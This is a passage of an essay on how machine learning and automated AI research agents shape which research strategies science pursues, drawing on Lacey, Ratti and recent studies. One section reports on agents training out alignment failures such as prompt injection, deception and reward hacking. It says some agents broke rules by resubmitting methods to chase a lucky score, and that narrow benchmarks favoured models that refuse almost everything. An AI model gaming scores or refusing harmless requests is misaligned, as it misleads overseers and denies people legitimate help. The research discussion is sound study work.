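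The career figures also need careful interpretation. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not, received 4.84 times more citations and led their first project 1.37 years sooner. But a scientist counted as a user after publishing one AI paper, and scientists who publish more have more chances to do that. Hao and colleagues therefore also compared scientists who took up AI in their third year with others whose early careers were similar. By the tenth year the users were publishing 9.61% more papers and receiving 24.45% more citations, much smaller advantages than in the first comparison. Scientists were not assigned to use AI, so even well-matched ones may have differed in ambition, money or colleagues. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully identify cause and effect.

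### Why AI papers cluster

Hao and colleagues found that how common AI is in a topic was almost unrelated to funding priorities and earlier citation counts, with correlations below 0.1. It was more closely related to the abundance of data, which they estimated by how often words such as "data" and "dataset" appear in a topic's titles and abstracts. That correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023.

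This is a rough estimate, since people who use machine learning are also likely to write "dataset" in their abstracts. Abundant data cannot be the whole explanation, because when the team sorted topics into ten tiers by data abundance, AI papers covered a narrower range than non-AI papers in every tier. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many groups were working on similar problems without building on each other's results.

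*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026), a second large study, used different methods to examine 227 million works from 46 fields, including the social sciences. It used a language model to pick out the sentences about methods in each abstract, to separate research that used AI from research that only mentioned it. It also found that research using AI was concentrated in a few topics. This research relied more than other research on familiar statistical methods, such as ordinary regression, and the study concluded that AI had so far changed ways of knowing rather little.

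That finding suggests that the strategy came before the tool, and that fields adopted machine learning easily because they had long collected measurements in a standard form. If so, machine learning spread where scientists already used a suitable strategy and strengthened that strategy, but did not lead anyone to adopt it.

Other research is more mixed. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI to more novelty overall, but to little novelty in the objects of research when scientists use AI only as a tool. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI can sometimes direct attention to neglected areas. It also describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI encourages scientists to fill gaps in well-understood fields, while sufficiently capable AI encourages them to explore new ones. Hao and colleagues' data end in early 2025, and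 AI has improved a great deal since, so the clustering they found may not last.

### Ratti on prediction and mechanism

Counts of papers are weak evidence of the kinds of theory scientists seek. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, the philosopher Emanuele Ratti (2026) argues that machine learning draws molecular biologists from explaining mechanisms towards predicting and classifying.

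His example is cancer genomics. Molecular biologists traditionally want to know the mechanism of a disease, meaning which molecules are involved, what each one does and how their activities are organised. Such an explanation has to be simple enough to follow. But machine learning models tend to perform better with more variables, and a good one may combine thousands. To turn the model into an explanation, biologists would have to match its parts to molecules and the relations between its parts to what the molecules do to one another. Ratti and the computer scientist Ezequiel López-Rubio argued in 2021 that biologists cannot do this.

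The same model may still sort tumours into types very well. Biologists can check its classifications against clinical and laboratory measures without understanding how the model produced them. Those who rely on such models therefore have a reason to rank predictive success above explanation, whatever they valued before.

Ratti calls this the "normativity" of machine learning, an idea he adapts from the philosopher Hans Radder. A technology works only if people behave in certain ways, as a railway requires people to keep off the tracks. Machine learning works well only if scientists supply suitable data and accept results of the kind it can give. Leo Breiman and Vladimir Vapnik, who helped to invent two of its most widely used methods, acknowledged this. Breiman contrasted seeking a function that predicts well with the older aim of a simple, understandable picture, and Vapnik also put prediction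 first.

### How much control scientists keep

Ratti is replying to Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who feared that machine learning would push human beings out of the centre of science. Humphreys pointed out that a neural network represents what it has learned across many units, in a form that may match no human concept. Scientists may then be unable to tell what the network's results depend on. For example, it might sort scans into cancer and non-cancer by a non-medical mark that happens to be in the images.

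Ratti thinks scientists have control to the extent that they can check whether a method meets the standards of their field and can follow how it produced its result. In his view, they lose control mainly when they want explanations. They still define the problem, choose and clean the data, and decide what counts as good performance, and each of these decisions involves values. For example, if a hospital in a poor district has patchy records, including them would make the data more representative but lower their quality, and somebody would have to decide which matters more.

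The choice of a performance score shows how such a judgement can disappear into a formula. If a program finds T tumours, misses M and raises A false alarms, a common score is

F = (1 + β²)T / [(1 + β²)T + β²M + A]

where the user picks β. Setting β to 1 gives the F1 score that Hao and colleagues used, which counts misses and false alarms equally. Setting it to 2 counts a miss four times as heavily. In the invented example of the 100 livers, a cut-off at grade 4 found 16 tumours, missed 4 and raised 4 false alarms, while a cut-off at grade 3 found 19, missed 1 and raised 16. With β at 1 the scores are 0.80 and 0.69, so the stricter cut-off wins. With β at 2 they are 0.80 and 0.83, and the laxer one wins. The toxicologist has to make the judgement about inductive risk that Douglas described, though she may make it by leaving a software setting alone.

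Ratti concludes that scientists keep partial control. They decide a great deal about how a system is built, but how the system works limits the aims they can use it for. He adds that every scientific method probably has a similar influence. Galileo's ramp, for example, was suited to questions about lengths and times.

His argument that biology has actually shifted is weaker than his argument that it is under pressure to shift. He relies mainly on cancer genomics and does not count how many biologists have stopped looking for mechanisms. The pressure is also weaker when scientists use a prediction as a starting point. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins but does not explain how they fold. Biologists then use the predicted shapes to work out how proteins bind to each other, which is a question about mechanism.

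### Comparing machine learning with Lacey's definition

Ratti does not discuss Lacey, so the following comparison is an inference from Lacey's definition of a decontextualizing strategy. Machine learning fits the part of that definition about data differently from the part about theories.

Machine learning fits the part about data fairly well. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point out that every machine learning technique needs a numerical signal to improve, and usually a lot of data in a form that computers can handle. They think this draws scientists towards what is easy to measure and encourages them to treat the rest as unimportant. Lacey describes a similar preference for quantities among researchers who use decontextualizing strategies.

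The fit is not complete. Unlike Galileo, machine learning researchers often work with data that nobody collected under controlled conditions, such as hospital records or satellite images. The data also don't have to start as numbers. A language model can sort interviews with farmers by the reasons they give for leaving the land, although the researcher will want to score how well it does this.

Machine learning also changes who selects the data. Ratti describes how psychiatrists used to choose which features of a brain scan a program should consider, such as the thickness of the cortex. With newer methods, people supply whole scans, and the training process determines which features the program uses. The psychiatrists have still chosen to study scans rather than, say, patients' accounts of their lives. But they have given up part of a decision that Lacey assigns to researchers, and they may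 not be able to find out which features those are.

The part about theories fits much less well, because a purely predictive model need not represent any underlying structure, process or law. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and his colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them accurately. They then adapted it to predict the forces on the planets and looked for a formula that would summarise its predictions. The formulas were nothing like Newton's law of gravitation, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

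But machine learning can also lead to laws. In 2022 Pablo Lemos and his colleagues built some physical principles into a neural network and trained it on about thirty years of positions of the Sun, planets and large moons. They then searched its output for a simple equation and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. Both teams used neural networks to study orbits, but they differed in how much physics they put in and what they trained the network to represent. These choices belong to M1.

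So using machine learning does not by itself commit a scientist to a decontextualizing strategy, though it does narrow the choice of data. A scientist who will accept any model that predicts well, whatever it represents, has also adopted a rule about theories, but that rule fits neither of Lacey's two families of strategies. Her models need not refer to underlying laws, as theories do under decontextualizing strategies, and they may account no better for the human or ecological setting.

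Purely predictive models also look weak by Lacey's standards at M3, because they explain little, though they may fit the data extremely well. Scientists could still accept a limited claim, such as that a certain program sorts tumours from certain hospitals with a known error rate. Keeping to that domain would matter more than usual, because a program that relied on a mark left by one hospital's scanner could fail at another without anyone understanding why.

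### Plentiful data, missing context and technological control

The evidence from Hao and colleagues is not enough to confirm Lacey's view. It does not show that AI pushes science further towards decontextualizing strategies and, through them, towards the control of nature that he thinks these strategies and modern values jointly favour. Scientists can favour topics with plentiful data, strip away context or serve technological control, and doing one does not require doing the others.

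Astronomers who train a program to sort millions of galaxies by shape have abundant data and leave out all human context, but they cannot control galaxies. Research on how life began also leaves out social context, but its data are scarce. Hao and colleagues expect the use of AI to leave questions about the origins of natural phenomena neglected. If they are right, some of the researchers who lose out will be using decontextualizing strategies. Conversely, someone with plentiful data about a village may use them to study its social life.

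Ecologists have used machine learning on data that include much local context. In 2023 Jörg Müller and his colleagues reported on sound recordings from the Chocó region of Ecuador, where forest is growing back on land once used for cacao or pasture. They compared recovering forests with working farmland and old forest. A neural network identified birds by their calls, and the mix of species it found tracked how far the forest had recovered. Among the animals that experts identified by ear, the mix of species was a good guide to recovery, but the number of species was a poor one. The researchers kept the history of land use in the study, and their results can help both people who want to restore a forest and people who want to use it.

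A study from Togo is harder to classify. During the COVID-19 pandemic the government wanted to send money to poor people but had no full register of them. Emily Aiken and her colleagues used surveys to train a program to predict poverty from mobile phone records. In 2022 they reported that it wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer eligible people than the government's alternatives, which selected people by area, though a complete register would have done better. The data were social and the purpose was to help the poor, but the program reduced each person's phone use to an estimate of how poor they were. It would have done little to explain why a district stayed poor. A context-sensitive strategy may require social data, but it also requires researchers who want an account of the setting.

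The indicators that Hao and colleagues used cannot distinguish these cases. Nobody can tell from the 768 numbers that give a paper's position whether its authors ignored context, let alone whose purposes it serves. To test Lacey's idea, somebody would have to read a sample of papers from before and after a field took up machine learning and record what each treated as a possible cause and what use its authors had in mind.

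### Values in machine learning papers

Some researchers have examined the values in machine learning papers, but they studied the discipline that develops the tools, not the sciences that borrow them. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) laid the philosophical groundwork by arguing that types of model, such as deep learning, organise research in the field, and that values helped shape the shift to deep learning after its success in a 2012 image-recognition contest. A type of model in this sense is close to what Lacey means by a strategy.

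The best-known early study, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021), examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane's doctoral thesis, describes how the team went through more than 3,500 sentences by hand. Two people read 40% of the papers to check that they agreed, and they agreed substantially but far from perfectly. Of the 59 values the team identified, the most common in the papers were performance, generalization, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm.

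Newer work covers far more papers in less depth. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, searched 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for words and phrases that signal ten values. Researchers in AI subfields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalizability and novelty, much as Birhane's team had found. Those who combined computing with another subject, such as biology, mentioned openness more often and novelty and efficiency less. The method partly measures writing habits, since it treats even the ordinary phrase "propose a technique" as a sign of novelty. The data also end just before chatbots became common.

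Several of these values match features of decontextualizing strategies. Such strategies favor quantitative evidence, and a result that generalizes holds when people move it from one setting to another. But performance and efficiency are not social values in Lacey's sense, since a program can be efficient at sorting galaxies, birds or applicants for aid. The papers rarely refer to social needs, which shows that their authors seldom thought they had to justify their work in those terms. They may have been serving the market, pursuing their curiosity or following the conventions of a conference paper.

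Scientists in other fields may absorb these values along with the tools. Hao and colleagues think AI users probably do well because their models score higher on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing methods. A biologist whose reviewers expect a benchmark score will have to care about performance as machine learning researchers define it. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

In medical imaging, researchers now choose between training their own model and adapting a foundation model, a large model that someone else has trained for many purposes. In *Foundational values for foundation models*, Baxter and Germani (2026) set out the values that could justify each choice, which they identified mainly by reasoning rather than by counting papers. A foundation model needs less new data and makes research faster and easier. A purpose-built model is easier to explain, which matters to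 doctors and to anyone who hopes to learn about a disease from the model.

Baxter and Germani also consider which choice would help researchers in poorer countries. A freely available foundation model can let a hospital with few scans and little money pursue its own questions, so a concern for justice may favour the model even though it is less explainable. But the hospital may then depend on whichever country stores and distributes the model.

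## Automated AI researchers: who chooses the strategy

A doctor who adapts a foundation model still decides what to study with it. Some companies now give a research problem to AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out long tasks. If the agents also choose the strategy, they make Lacey's M1 decision instead of people. Even if people choose it, the agents may still favour certain kinds of theory and data because of how people built, trained or deployed them. Lacey defined his moments for human scientists, so applying them to AI agents is an inference.

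### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, reported a well-documented case in August 2026. Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describe agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of other language models. The team gave them ten failures to work on, one at a time:

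- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief;
- jailbreaks, or complying with a harmful request when someone disguises it;
- prompt injection, or obeying an instruction hidden in a document or web page;
- power seeking, or taking harmful or covert steps to gain a needless advantage;
- deception, or stating under pressure what the model otherwise treats as false;
- hallucination, or making claims that a given source does not support;
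- social bias, or letting a person's demographic group determine what the model writes;
- privacy violation, or revealing personal information where it should not;
- reward hacking, or exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants;
- concealing uncertainty, or answering confidently without knowing.

For each failure, the team picked a small, openly available model that showed it. Four agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper explaining it, and submitted the code to another AI model, which checked for forbidden shortcuts such as training on the test questions. Each agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received a score, and posted the result where the other four could build on it.

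The score measures how much of the distance to perfect performance a method covers on a benchmark:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model answers honestly 40% of the time before training and 70% after, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, which favors methods that work on all of them. A method that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks has a higher ordinary average than one that closes 0.5 on each (0.63 against 0.50), but a lower geometric mean (0.43 against 0.50). The team also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

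The winning methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the winning method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never worked on. Most of the improvements also showed up in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour in another.

To compare the agents with people, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, while the agents made about 150 attempts on a typical failure. The highest of 150 noisy scores also tends to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the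 result as a direct comparison.

Anthropic presents the result more favourably in its public summary, which reports that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers 20%. The first figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the second averages all six human proposals. The automated researchers' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one.

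### Who decided what

People made the M1 decisions. The team chose failures that researchers had already studied widely and that a model in public use might plausibly show. They also chose the benchmarks, reading roughly 25 questions and 25 answers from each before accepting it. They decided that a solution had to be a way of training a model and that the evidence for it would be a score. The first rule limits the theories and the second selects the data, which is what Lacey says a strategy does.

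The strategy looks largely decontextualizing. Suppose a nurse consults a chatbot every night for a year and it agrees with her too readily. A researcher with a context-sensitive strategy might ask what she has stopped checking, whether her colleagues have noticed, and why the hospital bought the product. The agents could not have submitted answers to these questions, because the evaluation program accepted only trained models. Some benchmarks include simulated conversations or tasks, but not an actual workplace.

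The agents did nearly all the work at M2. They read papers, proposed methods, wrote code and ran the training, within limits on time and data that people had set. They broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two thirds of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

At M3, a high score is different from an established claim. People can judge by cognitive values alone whether a certain training method lowers a certain model's deception score. But the team had already made value judgements when it defined success, including how much general ability a model may lose. Every winning method lowered the model's score for following instructions, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods passed because the check reliably catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Someone who needs a model to follow a form exactly might have wanted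 a stricter check. Douglas would recognise the choice of how strict to make it as a judgement about which error is worse.

The companies that train models make the first decisions at M5. Anthropic has tried one step toward application by having a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, produce training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The company has published the code, so other developers can use the agents on their own models. The people who will talk to these models have had no part in deciding which failures matter most.

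### Do people still set the priorities?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes a similar division of labour across a whole company. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The company says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system.

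When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal share of it. People also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The first figure is weak evidence about who decides, because it counts words. One sentence can set a year's priorities, while the code to carry them out may run to thousands of lines. An agent that analyses experiments may influence priorities without planning anything, by reporting one result prominently and another in passing. The interventions show that people steer the agents, but correcting a faulty experiment is different from choosing what kind of experiment to run. OpenAI's statement may well be true, but to check it, outsiders would need records of decisions, such as which projects the company started and who first proposed them.

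Some systems choose more for themselves. Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the empirical loop*, describe one that formed its own hypotheses in psychology, tested them online with 288 people and wrote three papers. The first study tested whether people with more precise visual memory are also better at mentally rotating shapes, and found no correlation. But the system's makers, most of them employees of the company that owns it, had chosen the field, supplied three established tests and built it to screen ideas for novelty, feasibility and the potential for a breakthrough. It could run only online studies, so its hypotheses had to concern what individuals do at a screen.

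The most striking recent successes in mathematics also answer questions people had posed. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, mentions a combinatorics problem that Claude solved in a few hours after the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on it for weeks, and an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős that an OpenAI model disproved. In all these cases people retained most of M1. But an agent could still bring a strategy with it, through the score it optimizes, the texts and feedback people trained it on, or the institution that runs it.

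### What the score rewards

An agent that works towards a score keeps whatever raises the score and drops the rest. Anything the score leaves out doesn't affect the search unless people add a separate rule. The search can therefore favor measurable things even if the agent has no preference for them.

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when a score is too narrow. In one run, they scored the agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection instead of several. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second one, and it made the model worse on a third. In a similar test on jailbreaks, they separately checked whether the trained models still answered harmless requests. On one benchmark, methods that failed this check closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. A model can resist jailbreaks very well by refusing almost everything,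 so it would score well if the benchmark were the only measure.

The main experiment shows that using several benchmarks together can reduce the problem, since its improvements carried over to tests the agents had not worked on. Those tests were all of roughly the same kind, so although the results show that a method can succeed beyond the benchmarks used to find it, they don't show that the agents would have discovered a problem in the nurse's hospital. The team says that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it.

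Bisht and colleagues give an example from outside computing. Chemists who want better batteries can use an AI system to search for solid materials that conduct lithium ions well. They could also ask for materials that are easy to manufacture or recycle. Whoever picks conductivity chooses the research strategy, and the system searches according to it.

This explanation would be weaker if agents regularly reported, without being prompted, that their score was a poor guide and proposed measuring something else. It would also be weaker if researchers changed the score substantially and the agents kept proposing the same kind of research, because the strategy would then have to come from something other than the score.

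### What the models have read

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, including scientific papers. If Lacey is right that scientists have mostly used decontextualizing strategies, most of the natural science in that text follows them. Developers then train the model on human judgements of its answers. Bisht and colleagues cite experiments showing that this second stage makes a model's answers less varied, and argue that it moves the answers towards what the judges already believe. Agents also read new papers while they work, which can reinforce whatever is most common in the literature.

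Anthropic's agents converged strongly on known methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique, in which the model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. When the team gave five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. But convergence can mean that a method works. For two of the model failures, the agents abandoned their first approach when another scored better, so they were not simply repeating what they had read.

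Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026; a different Chen) make a broader comparison in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified the earlier papers that had probably inspired each one. They gave the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers to nine language models, asked for a new research idea, and sorted the human and model ideas by motivation and method. Only 12.1% of the human ideas were meant to connect separate bodies of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the language models' ideas, depending on the model. Synthesis was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas.

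The study's design probably explains part of this difference. The prompt asked the models to find gaps across several papers, which encouraged them to connect those papers. The human ideas had also survived experiments, revision and peer review, while the models' ideas were first drafts. One of the nine models, GPT-5.4-mini, did the sorting, although two of the researchers checked a sample and largely agreed with it.

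Bisht and colleagues tested whether using several models would produce more varied hypotheses than using one. They gave 12 models from four companies recent papers in materials science and biology and asked for hypotheses that would extend the work. In materials science, ten hypotheses from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models contained only 3.6. In biology, the figure rose from 2.6 to 3.1. The experiment compared models only with one another, so it can't show whether ten scientists who had read the same paper would have differed more.

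Neither study measures strategies in Lacey's sense. An idea that connects two bodies of work may link two proteins, or it may link a protein to a village's diet and so bring in the social setting. A varied set of ideas could also leave out the social setting. Both studies show that models produce a narrow range of ideas under certain conditions. This makes it more plausible that the models have inherited a strategy, but does not establish it.

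Someone could test this explanation directly by training two otherwise identical models, one on the usual scientific literature and one on a collection with far more context-sensitive research. If both proposed the same mixture of strategies, the literature would not be the cause. Comparing a model before and after its training on human judgements would show how much that training contributes.

### Who pays for the machines

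An institution that owns an AI research system decides which problems to give it and which results to pursue. Institutions made the same decisions for laboratories long before AI, and Lacey attributes the dominance of decontextualizing strategies largely to institutions. AI research systems could strengthen institutions' influence in two ways. Few organisations can afford the most powerful computers, so fewer people may set priorities. And Jeannot points out that such hardware becomes obsolete in three to five years, which pressures its owners to use it intensively and quickly. That would favour questions with fast answers over slower work such as a ten-year study of soil.

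Jeannot's main example is the Genesis Mission, a programme that the US Department of Energy announced in late 2025. It aims to double scientific productivity within ten years by connecting AI agents with the department's supercomputers and laboratories. Its fields include energy, materials, biotechnology, nuclear security and quantum computing. He argues that its priorities come from national security and industrial competition with China rather than from scientists.

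This shows that a government can direct AI research towards its own ends, but the Department of Energy worked on nuclear weapons and energy long before it had AI agents. Jeannot's essay does not measure any change in what the laboratories study. Showing that AI made a difference would require comparing the department's projects before and after it adopted the agents, ideally alongside those of laboratories that had not adopted them. If the mix of strategies changed in the same way in both groups, the agents would not be the cause.

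The ten failures Anthropic chose are problems that a company selling language models has reason to fix. That doesn't make them a bad choice, since users have reason to want them fixed too. But Anthropic says it did not measure political bias, which some users might have put near the top of the list. If organisations with very different purposes, such as a farmers' movement or a public health agency, ran similar agents and got research suited to their own purposes, that would show that the institution shapes the research and that the system adapts easily to different purposes.

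### Telling the model to follow another strategy

A general-purpose language model can plan a study of why a village gave up a crop, which a program that predicts the shapes of proteins can't do. Its training data includes anthropology and agroecology as well as genetics, and a researcher can ask it to plan interviews, compare ways of farming or look for harm to people outside the laboratory. Even if it favours decontextualizing strategies by default, a one-sentence instruction might change that.

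Anthropic's experiment offers some support. In two further runs, the team approved a method only if an AI judge found it sufficiently surprising. On a scale of 1 to 100, the surprise score of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The new methods matched or beat the earlier ones on the main score, though the sycophancy method did worse in the Petri audit. A simple rule therefore moved the agents well away from their usual methods, but it did not change their strategy, because they were still proposing ways to train a model.

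There is evidence that AI help can improve each person's work while making everyone's work more alike. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI ideas for new products were seven times as likely as human ones to rank in the top tenth but resembled one another more. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) proposes a method to keep a research community's ideas varied by suggesting different directions to different researchers while still matching each person's interests. A funder that had decided to support several strategies could use a similar method to spread projects across them.

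Making research less expensive could also help neglected strategies. OpenAI argues that as AI becomes more capable, work that once took too much specialist time becomes worth doing. OpenAI has businesses in mind and profits if people believe this, but the reasoning also applies to a farmers' group that could never afford a statistician.

How much the group would save depends on what makes its research expensive. In Wehr and colleagues' experiment, the AI system cost about $114 per study, while payments to participants came to about $4,500. The system saved money by replacing many hours of a psychologist's work, but it did not reduce the payments to participants. Context-sensitive research often requires people to visit farms for years, and AI reduces that cost much less than the cost of writing code.

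The neglected strategies could even become relatively more expensive. Suppose a laboratory study and a farm study each cost $100,000, and AI reduces the first to $20,000 and the second to $80,000. A funder can then afford more farm studies than before, but each one costs as much as four laboratory studies instead of one. A funder who counts publications will therefore be more tempted to choose the laboratory.

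A model that will follow any strategy also needs someone to tell it which one to use, so whoever writes its brief makes the choice at M1. If that person doesn't know there is a choice, they will get the default strategy.

### A test in agriculture

Researchers could measure that default by giving an open brief to several AI models and a group of agricultural scientists and asking them for proposals. The brief might say that a public agency will pay for a three-year project to improve farming in a certain region, with a short description of the region's soils, crops, incomes and diets. One version would state no values. A second would give economic growth as the goal, and a third would give food security, a healthy environment and more local control, which together the table below calls local well-being.

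An editor would put all the proposals into the same format and remove any mention of the stated values, so that raters could not tell who wrote a proposal or which brief it answered. The raters would need to look beyond vocabulary, since a proposal can mention "the community" and then measure only tonnes per hectare. They could ask which data each proposal calls for and whether any finding about people or their surroundings could change the conclusion. Because strategies differ by degree, the raters would score each proposal on a scale, and the researchers would set in advance the minimum score for counting it as context-sensitive.

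The following numbers are invented. They show how many of 100 proposals in each group the raters might count as context-sensitive.

| Values stated in the brief | Scientists | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| Economic growth | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| Local well-being | 65 | 70 | 22 |

When the brief states no values, both models favour decontextualizing strategies more than the scientists do. But Model A responds most to the request for local well-being, gaining 55 proposals, compared with 30 for the scientists and 7 for Model B. If real models behaved like A, writing better briefs would solve the problem, but if they behaved like B, people who wanted a different strategy would need a different model.

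With 100 independent proposals in each group, the first difference, 20 percentage points, would have a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 32 points. The experiment by Bisht and colleagues suggests that a model's proposals may be too similar to count as independent. If Model A's 100 proposals carried only as much information as 30 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 4 to 36 points. Researchers should therefore use many different regions and briefs instead of asking the same question a hundred times.

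The experimenters could use the same set-up to separate the possible causes. Suppose they told Model A that a panel would rank the proposals by yield in one season, and context-sensitive proposals fell from 70 to 25 even though the brief still asked for local well-being. The score would then matter more than the stated values. Or suppose they gave Model A a set of agroecology papers with the neutral brief, and the number rose from 15 to 40. What the model had read would then explain much of its default. The experiment could not test the influence of institutions, because the experimenters would be writing the briefs themselves. To test that, someone would have to collect the briefs that companies and governments actually give their agents.

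The result also depends on which scientists the researchers invite, since those from a seed company and those from an agroecology institute would probably give very different proposals. Even a model that matched the scientists exactly could still have inherited a strategy from them. Lacey thinks human science is already lopsided, and a model that learned from it would be expected to match it. The comparison can therefore show only whether AI makes the imbalance larger or smaller.

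### Should an AI that knew people's values choose the questions?

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) reject the proposal to let AI models choose the research questions, even if the models passed every such test and could also tell exactly what people valued. They assume for the sake of argument that AI is more accurate, more efficient and less biased than human scientists, so their case does not rest on the faults of current systems.

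Heidari and Mohseni hold that one indispensable aim of science is lasting human understanding that serves human ends. They argue that the people affected by research, and the institutions that represent them, should keep authority over its goals, priorities and uses, while scientists keep authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretations. They admit that the boundary is not sharp, because a choice of method can involve values. A choice of strategy in Lacey's sense falls on both sides, since it determines what scientists will measure and whose questions they can answer. On Heidari and Mohseni's view, scientists and the public would sometimes have to make such a choice together.

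Supporters of the proposal can point out that researchers and funding bodies make most decisions about what scientists study today, and the public has little say. An AI that accurately combined everyone's preferences might make choices that suit the public better than the ones researchers and funders make. Heidari and Mohseni accept this premise and welcome AI systems that summarise preferences or suggest research agendas. But they follow Philip Kitcher, who holds that people settle which questions are significant by deliberating with one another, and they deny that values are fixed facts a system could look up.

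They compare the choice of questions to an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the prediction would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting. Similarly, if an AI picked exactly the research programme that a community would have chosen, the community would still not have chosen it. They see today's poor deliberation as a reason to include more people.

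The analogy has some merit, but very little research funding involves anything like an election. When a company's board chooses a research programme, the people affected have not deliberated about the choice either. If the realistic alternatives are the board's choice and an AI's accurate summary of what people want, an argument about democratic authority gives no reason to prefer the board. The argument supports human choice only where the people affected, or others accountable to them, take part.

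Lacey's account of values provides a further argument, although he does not apply it to AI. He holds that values depend partly on factual beliefs, which research can undermine. Farmers may want more herbicide-tolerant seed because they believe no other method would control their weeds. An AI could report that preference accurately and recommend research on better seed. But if nobody has studied the other methods, neither the farmers nor the AI can know what the farmers would want after seeing the results of such studies. An AI that served only the farmers' present values could keep them from learning anything that might change those values.

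Deliberation alone doesn't solve this problem, because the farmers would also need evidence from a few studies under strategies that most of them do not yet favour. Heidari and Mohseni allow people to delegate routine choices as long as they set the standards for judging AI proposals, adopt proposals for reasons they can state, and keep real power to reject them. When people override a proposal, Heidari and Mohseni want them to do so openly, so that others can contest the decision. An agricultural agency could have an AI system draft several research plans, each based on a different strategy, and publish them with their costs. A council of farmers, labourers and consumers could then choose among them, or send them all back if none dealt with the problem that worried the members most.
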